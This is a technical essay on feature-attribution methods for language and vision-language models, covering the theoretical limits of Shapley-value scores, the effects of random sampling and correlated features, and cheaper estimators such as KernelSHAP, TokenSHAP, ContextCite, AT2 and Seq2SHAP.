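Ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores, and 65.6% with contrastive gradient scores. When the scores came from removing words, accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive advantage is statistically significant, but it is only about one and a half percentage points. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance with any of the explanations.

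A contrastive target works well for a vision-language model when one word is in dispute, such as the color of a green banana that the model might have called yellow. It is less useful for a paragraph, because the analyst would need a second paragraph as the foil. Once the two texts diverge, their later tokens follow different prefixes, so part of the difference in their probabilities comes from the texts themselves rather than from the image or the question.

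## What the axioms guarantee and what they do not

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only set of scores that satisfies all four axioms. But the axioms only govern how the scores relate to one another and to the total effect. People reading a heat map usually want to know something else, such as whether changing one word would change the answer. The axioms also assume that the value function gives one fixed number for each coalition, which isn't true when a model samples its responses at random.

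### Equal scores for different behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from any complete and linear method can be no better than guessing for answering questions about what a model does near a particular input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Linearity here is a weak form of additivity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input feature, each feature's score must equal the score its own function would give it.

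The problem already appears with a single input x and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f(0), whatever the function does in between or nearby. Here are three models at x = 1:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a small change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output changes |
| f(x) = min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| f(x) = max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output changes |

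The first two models have the same score, but the second is flat around x = 1. The first and third are identical near x = 1 but have different scores. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a function like those in the table keeps its score when it is part of a larger sum. The central lemma is that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

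"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose someone looks at the scores and decides whether the model's output depends on small changes to one input. The sensitivity of their rule is the probability that it answers "yes" when the output does depend on them, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when it doesn't. Both are worst-case figures, the lowest over all the models in question. The theorem states that

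specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability τ has sensitivity τ and specificity 1 − τ, so guessing already reaches this limit. The proof uses two models with the same scores, one sensitive and one not. A rule that uses only the scores must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

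The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must have a range of possible values around its actual one, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem does not apply, and most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly.

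Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against relying on the scores even for models that people actually train, where these worst-case figures may not apply. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that, given a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

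The image experiments treated single pixels as features and changed each by up to 10% of its range. People rarely ask how such changes affect a model's output, so the result is little evidence about heat maps over patches or objects.

The theorem also doesn't cover text directly when the players are words that are either in the input or out of it. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is in or out has only two. A similar ambiguity appears all the same. Suppose a document has two relevant sentences, A and B, and three models respond to them like this:

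| Model | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley values | Fall when only A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence adds something | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either sentence is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |
| Both sentences are needed | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |

All three sets of scores satisfy every axiom, but a user who sees 0.4 beside sentence A can't tell whether deleting that sentence would change nothing or remove the whole effect.

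#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also reach a positive conclusion. If someone can state concretely what they want to know, they can often find out by running the model on suitably changed inputs. To learn whether small changes to one input matter, for example, they can try n random changes and answer "yes" if any of them moves the output. This test never gives a false alarm. It can miss an effect, but a function with a limited slope can't change and change back within an arbitrarily narrow range, so enough random tries will find it. For an effect of size ε within a range δ, and a slope of at most L, the sensitivity is

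1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

For text, testing a specific change directly often takes less work than attribution. To find out whether a summary would still contain an invented fact without the source's second paragraph, a user can delete that paragraph and generate the summary again, several times if the model samples at random. This is leave-one-out, except that the user compares the actual responses instead of scores. It doesn't help someone who has no particular change in mind and wants to know where to look first, which is the more common reason for making a heat map.

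### When the model samples its responses

Scoring a fixed response gives each coalition the same value every time, apart from small numerical differences. If the software instead generates a new response for each coalition by sampling tokens at random, the value can differ between runs.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which axioms survive. Completeness is the first to go, as an example with two players shows. Let I be the photograph and Q the question:

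φ_I = ½ [v(I) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(I, Q) − v(Q)]

φ_Q = ½ [v(Q) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(I, Q) − v(I)]

When we add the two lines, v(I) and v(Q) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If both values are fixed, they cancel, leaving v(I, Q) − v(∅). But if the software generates a new response each time it needs a value, v(I) might be 0.9 in the first line and 0.5 in the second. That leaves an error of ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 in the total. With more players there are more such pairs, and their errors need not cancel.

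These errors have no preferred direction, however. Let V(S) be the average value of coalition S over all the responses that the model might give. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of coalition values, so its average over repeated runs is the same weighted sum of the V(S). The average scores are therefore the Shapley values of V, and they add up exactly to V(N) − V(∅). Completeness fails in a single run but still holds in expectation. (If the value is a similarity to an original response, that response has to stay the same throughout.)

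#### What caching does

The simplest remedy is to store each coalition's value when the software first computes it and reuse it afterwards. In the example, v(I) is then 0.9 in both lines and cancels. Naudot and colleagues show that this cached version satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They leave additivity out of their analysis because they never combine value functions.

Caching does not reduce the variation between runs. Each coalition appears exactly once in a player's score, so the cache has no second draw to replace. If the draws are independent, the score has the same variance with or without the cache. The cached scores add up to the difference between one stored draw for the full input and one for the empty input, and a new run would store different draws. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is.

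The main advantage of caching is that it requires fewer model runs. With ten players, the uncached calculation takes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 runs, while the cached one takes 1,024. Using 10,240 runs, one could instead generate ten responses for every coalition and store their average. The scores would then add up exactly, and their variance would be a tenth as large. Averaging without storing the averages also reduces the noise but, as Naudot and colleagues note, doesn't make the scores from a single calculation add up.

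They also analyse leave-one-out and a sliding-window method, two variants that need less computation. The sliding-window method moves a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values for the players inside the window while keeping everything outside it in the input, and averages each player's scores over all the windows that contain it. This method is equivalent to leave-one-out when the window holds one player, and to the ordinary Shapley value when the window covers the whole prompt.

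| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Model runs for 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new draw each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three players | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the dummy axiom are weaker guarantees than they seem, because they apply only to the observed values. Under the dummy axiom, a word gets a score of zero if the observed values with and without it are always equal. But when the model samples at random, those values come from separate responses and will usually differ a little even if the word has no influence, so an irrelevant word will usually get a small positive or negative score. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the coalitions with and without the word have separate cache entries.

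The sliding window breaks symmetry even when nothing is random. Naudot and colleagues give an example with four players in the order a, b, c, d and a window of two. The value is 1 for the coalition {a, b}, 1 for {b, c}, 2 for all four players, and 0 for every other coalition. In this game a and c are interchangeable. The scores printed in the paper (1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0) don't follow from its own algorithm, since they result from removing the players outside the window instead of keeping them. The algorithm as written gives the scores in the middle column:

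| Player | Sliding window | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 2/3 |
| c | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| d | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total | 13/4 | 2 |

The conclusion still holds after the correction. The scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get different scores because of their positions, although they play the same role. Player a is at the edge and belongs to only one window, where it scores 1, while c belongs to two and scores only 1/2 in the one it shares with d. If c enters that window first, the value falls from 1 to 0, and if it enters after d, the value rises from 0 to 2. Two phrases with the same effect in a prompt could likewise get different scores because of their positions.

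#### The experiments

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. Each prompt had four to ten symptoms, and each symptom was a player. They used GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, which allows only a little randomness. A coalition's value was the similarity between the embedding of its response and that of the response to the full prompt. They took the uncached Shapley values as the standard and measured the cosine similarity between those values and each variant's scores.

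The cached version's agreement with this standard varied least as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out varied most, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two full Shapley calculations and roughly linearly for the other two.

The standard is itself a single noisy sample. Cached and uncached scores have the same expected values, so any difference between them is sampling noise. Another variant can therefore be called worse only if its scores are further from the standard than the cached scores are. Cosine similarity can also be high when all the scores are positive, even if the rankings differ. Three equal scores and three scores in the ratio 3:2:1 have a cosine of 0.93, although only the second list ranks the items. The experiments are better evidence of how much computation each variant needs than of which variant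 is reliable.

### Adding up as a test of quality

Completeness is easy to check, but satisfying it does not show that the scores are good, because any list of numbers can be adjusted to satisfy it. If the scores add up to too little, one can divide the shortfall equally among the players and add it to their scores.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do this with Seq2SHAP, a small network they trained to predict Shapley values for a vision-language model. They checked the axioms on 32 examples with 802 players in all. After the correction, the predicted scores missed the required total by about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions missed a freshly computed total by 11% on average and by 51% at worst. The researchers attribute this to measurement noise.

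The two methods did about equally well on the dummy axiom. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues looked for players that never changed the value by more than 5% of the total in the coalitions they tried. The average size of these players' scores was 0.20 standard deviations with Seq2SHAP and 0.17 with KernelSHAP. Only five players met the condition, so the small difference means nothing. But Seq2SHAP's near-perfect total didn't make it better at giving irrelevant players a score of zero.

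#### Models that switch between experts

Conversely, scores can fail to add up and still rank the inputs usefully. Nguyen, whose Attribution Contract sets out the choices behind a score, found an example in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many alternative blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token through only the few that score highest.

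This is a problem for Integrated Gradients. The router may switch to a different expert somewhere along the path from the baseline to the input, which makes the output jump, and gradients don't capture the jump. For example, a function that equals x below 0.5 and x + 1 from there on rises by 2 between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only half of the rise, and taking more steps along the path doesn't recover the rest.

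Nguyen tested OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 questions and measured the residual, the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. When the router selected experts again at every step, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The residual can exceed 100% because a coarse sum can overshoot. All three step counts are within the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

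Nguyen then froze the routing, so that the model used the experts chosen for the real input at every point on the path. The median residual fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The residual was lower than with recomputed routing on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200. The same software was accurate to within one part in 100,000 on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same general pattern.

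Freezing the routing changes what the scores explain. If the word "colour" affects the answer partly by sending tokens to a different expert, the frozen calculation leaves that part out of the word's score. Shapley values based on removal avoid this problem because they use only the output for each coalition. A jump in the output counts like any other change, and the exact scores sum to the total change in output regardless of the routing.

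The incomplete scores were still useful. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores and, in a second test, restored them in that order. The rankings beat random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens in the removal test and 78% in the restoration test. A large residual was only a weak sign of a poor ranking, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22 between the residual and success in the two tests. Beating a random order is a weak test of quality, so the rankings may not have been good. Still, discarding every explanation with a large residual would throw out many that contain information.

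Nguyen correctly points out that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on this model, because the method isn't complete here. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the scores can be uninformative about small changes, but the fact that they miss the total by half doesn't make them informative.

### Retrained models and words that occur together

Another impossibility result concerns rankings rather than totals. Features are collinear when they are so strongly correlated that each carries much the same information. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the scores of the model it describes, and a stable ranking is the same for every model trained in the same way. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which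 is that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair.

To prove this, suppose two training runs on the same data, with different random seeds, produce equally good models. Feature j scores higher than feature k in the first model and lower in the second. A ranking without ties must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then put j above k for the second model too, which contradicts that model's scores.

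Caraker and colleagues have checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The substantive part of the argument is its premise that retraining reverses the order. They show that this holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them.

The experiments mostly used tabular data and ranked features by average importance over a whole dataset. In a breast cancer dataset, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order unstable, since two other features with a correlation of 0.82 flipped in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important. In a wider survey of 77 datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order flipped in more than 10% of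 the retrained models.

Some of the instability in the breast cancer experiment came from the test data, which also changed with each seed. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 were unstable in the original setup and 102 were unstable when the test data stayed the same.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. On the breast cancer pair, the order still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. There were no flips with averages over 50, but the study had only 50 models, so there was only one such average.

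#### How far this applies to text

Words that occur together could plausibly behave like correlated columns in a table. If nearly every training text that contains "Eiffel" also contains "Tower", one model might rely more on the first word and another on the second. The proof would also cover this case, since it requires only two models that rank the same two players in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues offer some early evidence that this happens. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of sentences five times with different random seeds. For 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, including "not" and "bad", the token that received more attention differed between models. When the researchers added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies of the model, 88% of pairs were unstable. However, ordinary training may never produce models that differ in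 that way. The researchers call the results suggestive and do not claim to have extended the theorem. The experiment also measured attention weights rather than Shapley values.

A second test used actual SHAP scores for models that classified newsgroup posts by their words. Over the whole collection, only two pairs of words swapped rank more than 10% of the time, since most words are only weakly correlated. Rankings within individual posts were much less stable, and the top word was unstable in 60% of posts. The result for individual posts matters more for explaining a single answer.

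None of this limits what can be said about one particular model. A deployed model has fixed weights, so its exact Shapley values for a given input and value function, and their order, are also fixed. The result matters when someone generalises from one model to others, for example by reporting that vision-language models rely on the noun more than the adjective, or by reusing an old explanation after the developer retrains the model.

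Treating words that occur together as a single player avoids having to rank them against each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this grouping by proving that scores for individual features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. With "Eiffel Tower" as one player, the scores can no longer show which of the two words the model used. But when two words nearly always appear together, which one the model uses may depend on little more than the random seed.

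## Estimating Shapley values when every coalition costs a model run

An input with 32 players has 2³² coalitions, or about 4.3 billion. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues took 23.37 seconds to run 1,500 coalitions through Qwen3-VL-8B, a mid-sized vision-language model, on one graphics processor. At that speed, running all 4.3 billion would take about two years, and the result would explain a single yes-or-no answer. Researchers can instead sample a number of coalitions that grows linearly with the number of players n, such as 2n + 1. For 32 players, that means 65 coalitions, or about one in every 66 million.

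Explaining a written response can multiply the computation in two ways. If the analyst explains each token separately, every token has its own cooperative game. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) describes rerunning KernelSHAP for each token as the usual practice. If the model instead writes a new response for every coalition, the decoder must generate it one token at a time. For a caption of 20 tokens and 2,048 coalitions, either approach takes about 41,000 decoder steps.

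Fixed-response scoring avoids most of this. A decoder given the whole response as input computes the next-token probabilities at every position in one pass, so one run per coalition provides the values for every token's game. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues calculate that this makes each run longer by a factor of (L + T)/L, where L is the length of the input and T the length of the response. With an input of 1,000 positions and a response of 50 tokens, each run is 5% longer. They describe this extension but tested only one-word answers. It also requires token probabilities, so anyone who has only the output text must still regenerate responses.

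### Fewer and larger players

Removing one player halves the number of coalitions, so the simplest way to reduce model runs is to divide the input into fewer parts. Cafagna and colleagues use 8 to 12 image regions derived from the model's image encoder. The encoder's last layer holds a grid of activations, with many numbers at each position. Deep Feature Factorization approximates this grid as a sum of k non-negative patterns, each with a heat map showing where in the image it is active. The researchers enlarge the heat maps to the size of the image, convert them to binary masks, and add one more mask for the remaining area. Ten patterns give 11 players and 2,048 coalitions, few enough to run the model on all of them.

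They also use one game per caption instead of one per token. For each coalition, the model (OFA, which can caption images and answer questions about them) writes a new caption, and the value is based on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original captions. Like embedding comparisons in general, this handles negation poorly. Using one game per caption also produces a single heat map, which can't show that one region led to the noun and another to the verb.

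Evaluating every coalition eliminates sampling error, but the regions themselves may be poor units. In one photograph of a person drinking, some regions matched the face, the glass and the shirt, while others were geometric patterns along the edges and corners. The regions can also overlap. The overlap averaged only 0.77% of the pixels over 1,000 images, but in one example, assigning the shared pixels to a single region visibly changed the scores. Of the 40 explanations the researchers inspected, about 10% differed to some extent from those for an ordinary grid of squares.

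Fourteen AI researchers rated the two kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The encoder's regions averaged 2.18 for detail, against 2.46 for the squares, and 2.32 for satisfaction, against 2.51. For completeness, the squares were about level with the regions, at 2.48 against 2.50. The raters agreed only weakly, and their ratings measure plausibility. The study therefore supports using these regions to make heat maps more readable, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness.

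Whole objects are another natural choice of region, as in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025). One network detects the objects in a photograph and another traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides some of the objects, runs the model again with the same question, and compares the embeddings of the two responses. It needs only the model's text responses, so it works with commercial models such as GPT-4o. It took 15 to 74 seconds per image, depending on the model.

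Hiding an object cleanly is difficult because a mask that follows its outline exactly leaves a recognisable silhouette, while a rectangle may cover parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt uses a rectangle that leaves the neighbours uncovered. To test the scores, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs and name the object each question was about. With this mask, PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score in 50% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 53% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, 61% for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 37% for always choosing the most central object. PixelSHAP therefore did better than a crude guess for all four models, but the object a question is about need not be the one the model used.

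PixelSHAP is fast largely because it runs few coalitions. It first hides each object alone, which Goldshmidt says already achieves a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, and then adds some random combinations. Hiding each object alone is leave-one-out, which gives zero to both of two redundant objects, such as two dogs when the question is whether there is a dog. If such images are rare, an average correlation can be high even when the method fails on all of them.

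Goldshmidt cites *TokenSHAP* for the 92% figure, but that paper tested text prompts, not images, and measured cosine similarity instead of correlation. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here because it can be high even when the rankings differ.

### Choosing which coalitions to run

The sampling procedure in *TokenSHAP* always runs the n prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random selection of other coalitions. A token's score is then

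φᵢ = (mean value of the sampled coalitions with i) − (mean value of those without i)

and the software rescales the scores at the end. This formula looks like an average marginal contribution, but what it estimates depends on the sample. Suppose the sample holds only the n prompts that lack one token, and let dᵢ be the drop in value when token i is removed. The formula then gives

φᵢ = (n dᵢ − Σ dⱼ) / (n − 1)

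which ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. If the sample holds every coalition, the formula gives the Banzhaf value, because it counts all coalitions equally. At neither extreme does it give the Shapley value, although the Banzhaf value is often close, as it was for the banana.

In the paper's own test, the estimates were already fairly similar to the true Shapley values without any random coalitions. Adding a few random coalitions added noise without a clear gain, and accuracy rose above the starting level only when the sample reached about 40% of all coalitions. That is about 409 runs for a prompt of ten tokens, compared with ten for leave-one-out, and about 419,000 runs for twenty tokens. Small samples are probably noisy because the coalitions with a given token and those without it also differ in their other tokens, and these differences average out only in large samples.

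Another experiment inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the original words. The gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.019 when a language model rated the words directly. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017, although they should produce none on average, so much of TokenSHAP's gap could be due to chance.

#### Running the heaviest coalitions first

KernelSHAP gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. Cafagna and colleagues therefore generate coalitions in decreasing order of weight and stop when the budget runs out. Repeated runs use the same coalitions, so sampling adds no variation between them. The squared error, measured against exact values computed from all coalitions, was orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling.

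However, they tested budgets of a half, a quarter and an eighth of all coalitions. For 32 players, even an eighth is 537 million coalitions. With a budget of about 2n coalitions, where n is the number of players, the procedure covers only those that contain one player or all but one, so coalitions of sizes in between don't affect the scores. The regression sets each score to the midpoint between the player's value on its own and its leave-one-out score, then adds the same amount to every score so that they sum to the correct total.

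This can hide a pattern completely. Suppose an image has 32 patches and the model recognises the banana whenever it receives any two of four particular patches. No single patch is enough, and removing any one patch from the full image changes nothing, so all 32 midpoints are zero. The adjustment then gives every patch 1/32 of the total, whereas the exact Shapley values are 1/4 for each of the four patches and zero for the other 28. A random sample would include coalitions that distinguish the four patches from the rest, though its estimates would be noisy.

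#### Getting more from each run

A run can also contribute to more than one player's score. Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha (2026), in *mllm-shap*, present a software package for models that process text and audio. One of its five estimators uses complementary contributions, which compare a coalition S with all the players outside it:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [ average of v(S) − v(N∖S) over coalitions S of size k that contain i ]

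where k runs from 1 to n. This is an exact way to write the Shapley value. For the image region I in the banana example, the averages for sizes one, two and three are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, and their mean is 0.483, as before. The advantage is that the same pair of runs gives v(S) − v(N∖S) for every player in S and, with the sign reversed, for every player outside it. An ordinary marginal contribution informs only the score of the player that enters.

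The package combines this with Neyman allocation, which spends more of the budget on groups of coalitions whose values vary most. Muszyński and colleagues report that the combination outperforms random sampling. They also group audio tokens by speech sound, which reduces the "coalition space" by 10 to 50 times. The gain is modest if that refers to the number of coalitions, since removing just four players already divides that number by 16, but far larger if it refers to the number of players. Either way, moments within a group no longer get separate scores.

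### Replacing the model with something cheaper

Another approach uses a limited number of model runs to learn an approximation of how the model responds to missing parts, then computes the scores from that approximation. *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for one image and answer at a time. It divides the image into 144 patches, masks random sets of them 1,000 times, and records how probable the original answer remains. It then trains a tiny two-layer neural network to predict this probability from a list of 144 zeros and ones, one per patch. Finally, it estimates the Shapley values by sampling coalitions and evaluating them with the tiny network, which takes almost no compute per coalition.

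The sampling error in the second step can be made arbitrarily small, but the scores still describe the tiny network. Zhu and colleagues tested the heat maps by removing parts of the image and did not compare the scores with exact or heavily sampled Shapley values of the full model. That comparison would be useful because, if each patch has an even chance of being masked, nearly all the training images keep between 54 and 90 patches. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so about three quarters of the weight falls on sizes that almost never occurred in the tiny network's training. An explanation still took about 150 seconds on four graphics processors for a model with 7 billion parameters.

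#### ContextCite

A simpler approximation needs fewer runs. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*, explains a response based on a long text by fitting a linear function to the probability of the fixed response. The players are usually sentences. The software deletes a random half or so of them, measures the probability p of the original response, and repeats this with other random deletions. It then chooses an intercept b and weights wᵢ that minimise

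Σ [ log(p / (1 − p)) − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the sampled coalitions, and zᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present. The weights are the attribution scores. The expression log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit of the probability, can take any value, which suits a linear function better than a probability between 0 and 1. For a long response, p is tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

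The last term reduces the number of model runs needed. It penalises every nonzero weight and so sets most of them to exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica with 32 runs, although the text had 98 sentences. The penalty makes it possible to estimate 98 weights from 32 measurements as long as only a few sentences matter, which the researchers found was usually so in summaries of news articles and answers to questions. If a response depends a little on many sentences, the penalty may set real effects to zero.

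ContextCite resembles KernelSHAP, since both fit a linear function to sampled coalitions, but they estimate different things.

| | KernelSHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions that count most | Nearly empty and nearly full | All equally, so most keep about half the players |
| Sum of the scores | Must equal v(N) − v(∅) | Unconstrained |
| Penalty on the scores | None in the basic version | LASSO |
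| Result with unlimited samples | Shapley values | Banzhaf values of the logit, if the penalty is removed |

With 98 sentences, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of one sentence about 25 times as often as coalitions of 49. ContextCite hardly ever draws a coalition of one, so its scores describe what a sentence adds when about half the text is present. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the scores don't divide the total effect among the sentences.

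Cohen-Wang and colleagues accordingly tested the scores against the effects of deleting sentences rather than against Shapley values. They deleted new random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained, and measured how well these sums ranked the actual probabilities of the response. They also measured how far the log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity. In another test, they hid in the text an instruction that changed the model's response, and ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that ContextCite finds a single dominant cause, though that is the easiest case for a method that assumes few causes.

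#### Exact scores for a different predictor

Exact Shapley values are feasible to compute if the substitute is simple enough. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor. It stores every token of the source text with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token of the response, it looks up the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the words before that token. These entries vote on what the token should be, with closer matches weighted more heavily. The value of a coalition is 1 if the vote yields the token that the model wrote and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm computes all the Shapley values for this game exactly, in time quadratic in the number of tokens.

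The drawback is that the method never runs the language model on any coalition. The formula also allows a positive score only for a source token identical to the one in the response. If the response contains "green", an occurrence of "green" in the source can get credit, but the words "not yet ripe" cannot, even if they led the model to write it. Xiao and colleagues report gains of 11–23% over earlier methods at finding the source tokens behind specific words in a response. The method suits someone who wants to check where a number or a name appears in the source rather than find out what influenced the model.

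### Learning to predict the scores

All these methods start again for every new response. An alternative, called amortisation, is to train a predictor once on many examples. Training takes a lot of computation, but the predictor can then produce each new set of scores with very little.

A small predictor can work well. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reconsider attention weights, which are unreliable as scores when averaged over the whole model. A language model computes attention in many separate units, called heads, and some heads are far more informative than others. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ per head and scores source i as

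wᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to source i while the model writes the response)

AT2 learned its coefficients from 64,000 model runs, 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, by fitting its scores to the observed changes in probability. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite fits a separate linear function to each response, using 32 runs or more, so AT2 makes up for its training runs after about 2,000 responses. AT2 performed about as well as such fits with many runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself. AT2 needs access to the model's attention weights and, like ContextCite, predicts the effects of deletion rather than estimating Shapley values.

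#### Seq2SHAP

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a neural network, the explainer, to estimate all the Shapley values for an input in one pass. Training minimizes KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over many inputs. Each training step needs the values of new coalitions, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large vision-language model. FastSHAP also assumes that every input has the same length.

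Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues adapted the idea in Seq2SHAP, a five-step method they developed to compute a summary score for how much a model relies on its language prior.

1. **Caching coalitions.** For each training example, the software draws 512 coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights, runs the vision-language model on each, and stores the results. Every second coalition is the complement of the one before, which reduces the noise. An example has about 25 players on average, so 512 coalitions are a tiny sample of some 34 million.

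2. **Masking attention.** The software removes players by blocking attention to them. To check this removal rule, the researchers blocked all the image tokens and compared the answer probabilities with those from a prompt without an image. The difference, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.37. It was 1.38 or more for the alternatives, which included blurring, grey or black pixels, and average embeddings.

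3. **Computing targets.** For each example, the software fits KernelSHAP's regression to the cached coalitions. With so modest a sample, the targets are noisy. But the noise differs from one example to the next, and a network trained on thousands of examples tends to learn what they have in common.

4. **Training the explainer.** The explainer is a small transformer with six layers. For each token, it takes the vector that the vision-language model computes halfway through its own layers, together with a number for how far the model's answer is from the language prior. It outputs one score per token and averages the scores within each player. Training rewards it for matching the direction of the target scores, separately for image and text, and for reproducing the summary score.

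5. **Restoring completeness.** The software corrects the total by adding the same amount to every prediction, which leaves the order of the players unchanged.

To explain a new answer, Seq2SHAP needs one model run on the full input, one on the text alone, and one pass through the explainer. The correction also uses the answer probabilities with all players removed, which the two model runs don't seem to cover, but a third run would make little difference. The next table compares Seq2SHAP's speed and accuracy with KernelSHAP's on two sets of questions, POPE and VLind-Bench-LP. Accuracy here is the correlation between each method's summary score and the one from KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

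| Method | POPE | VLind-Bench-LP | Model runs | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 coalitions | reference | reference | 1,500 | 23.37 |
| KernelSHAP, 850 coalitions | 0.9988 | 0.9990 | 850 | 13.42 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.9940 | 0.9955 | 200 | 3.30 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.9887 | 0.9914 | 2 | 0.13 |

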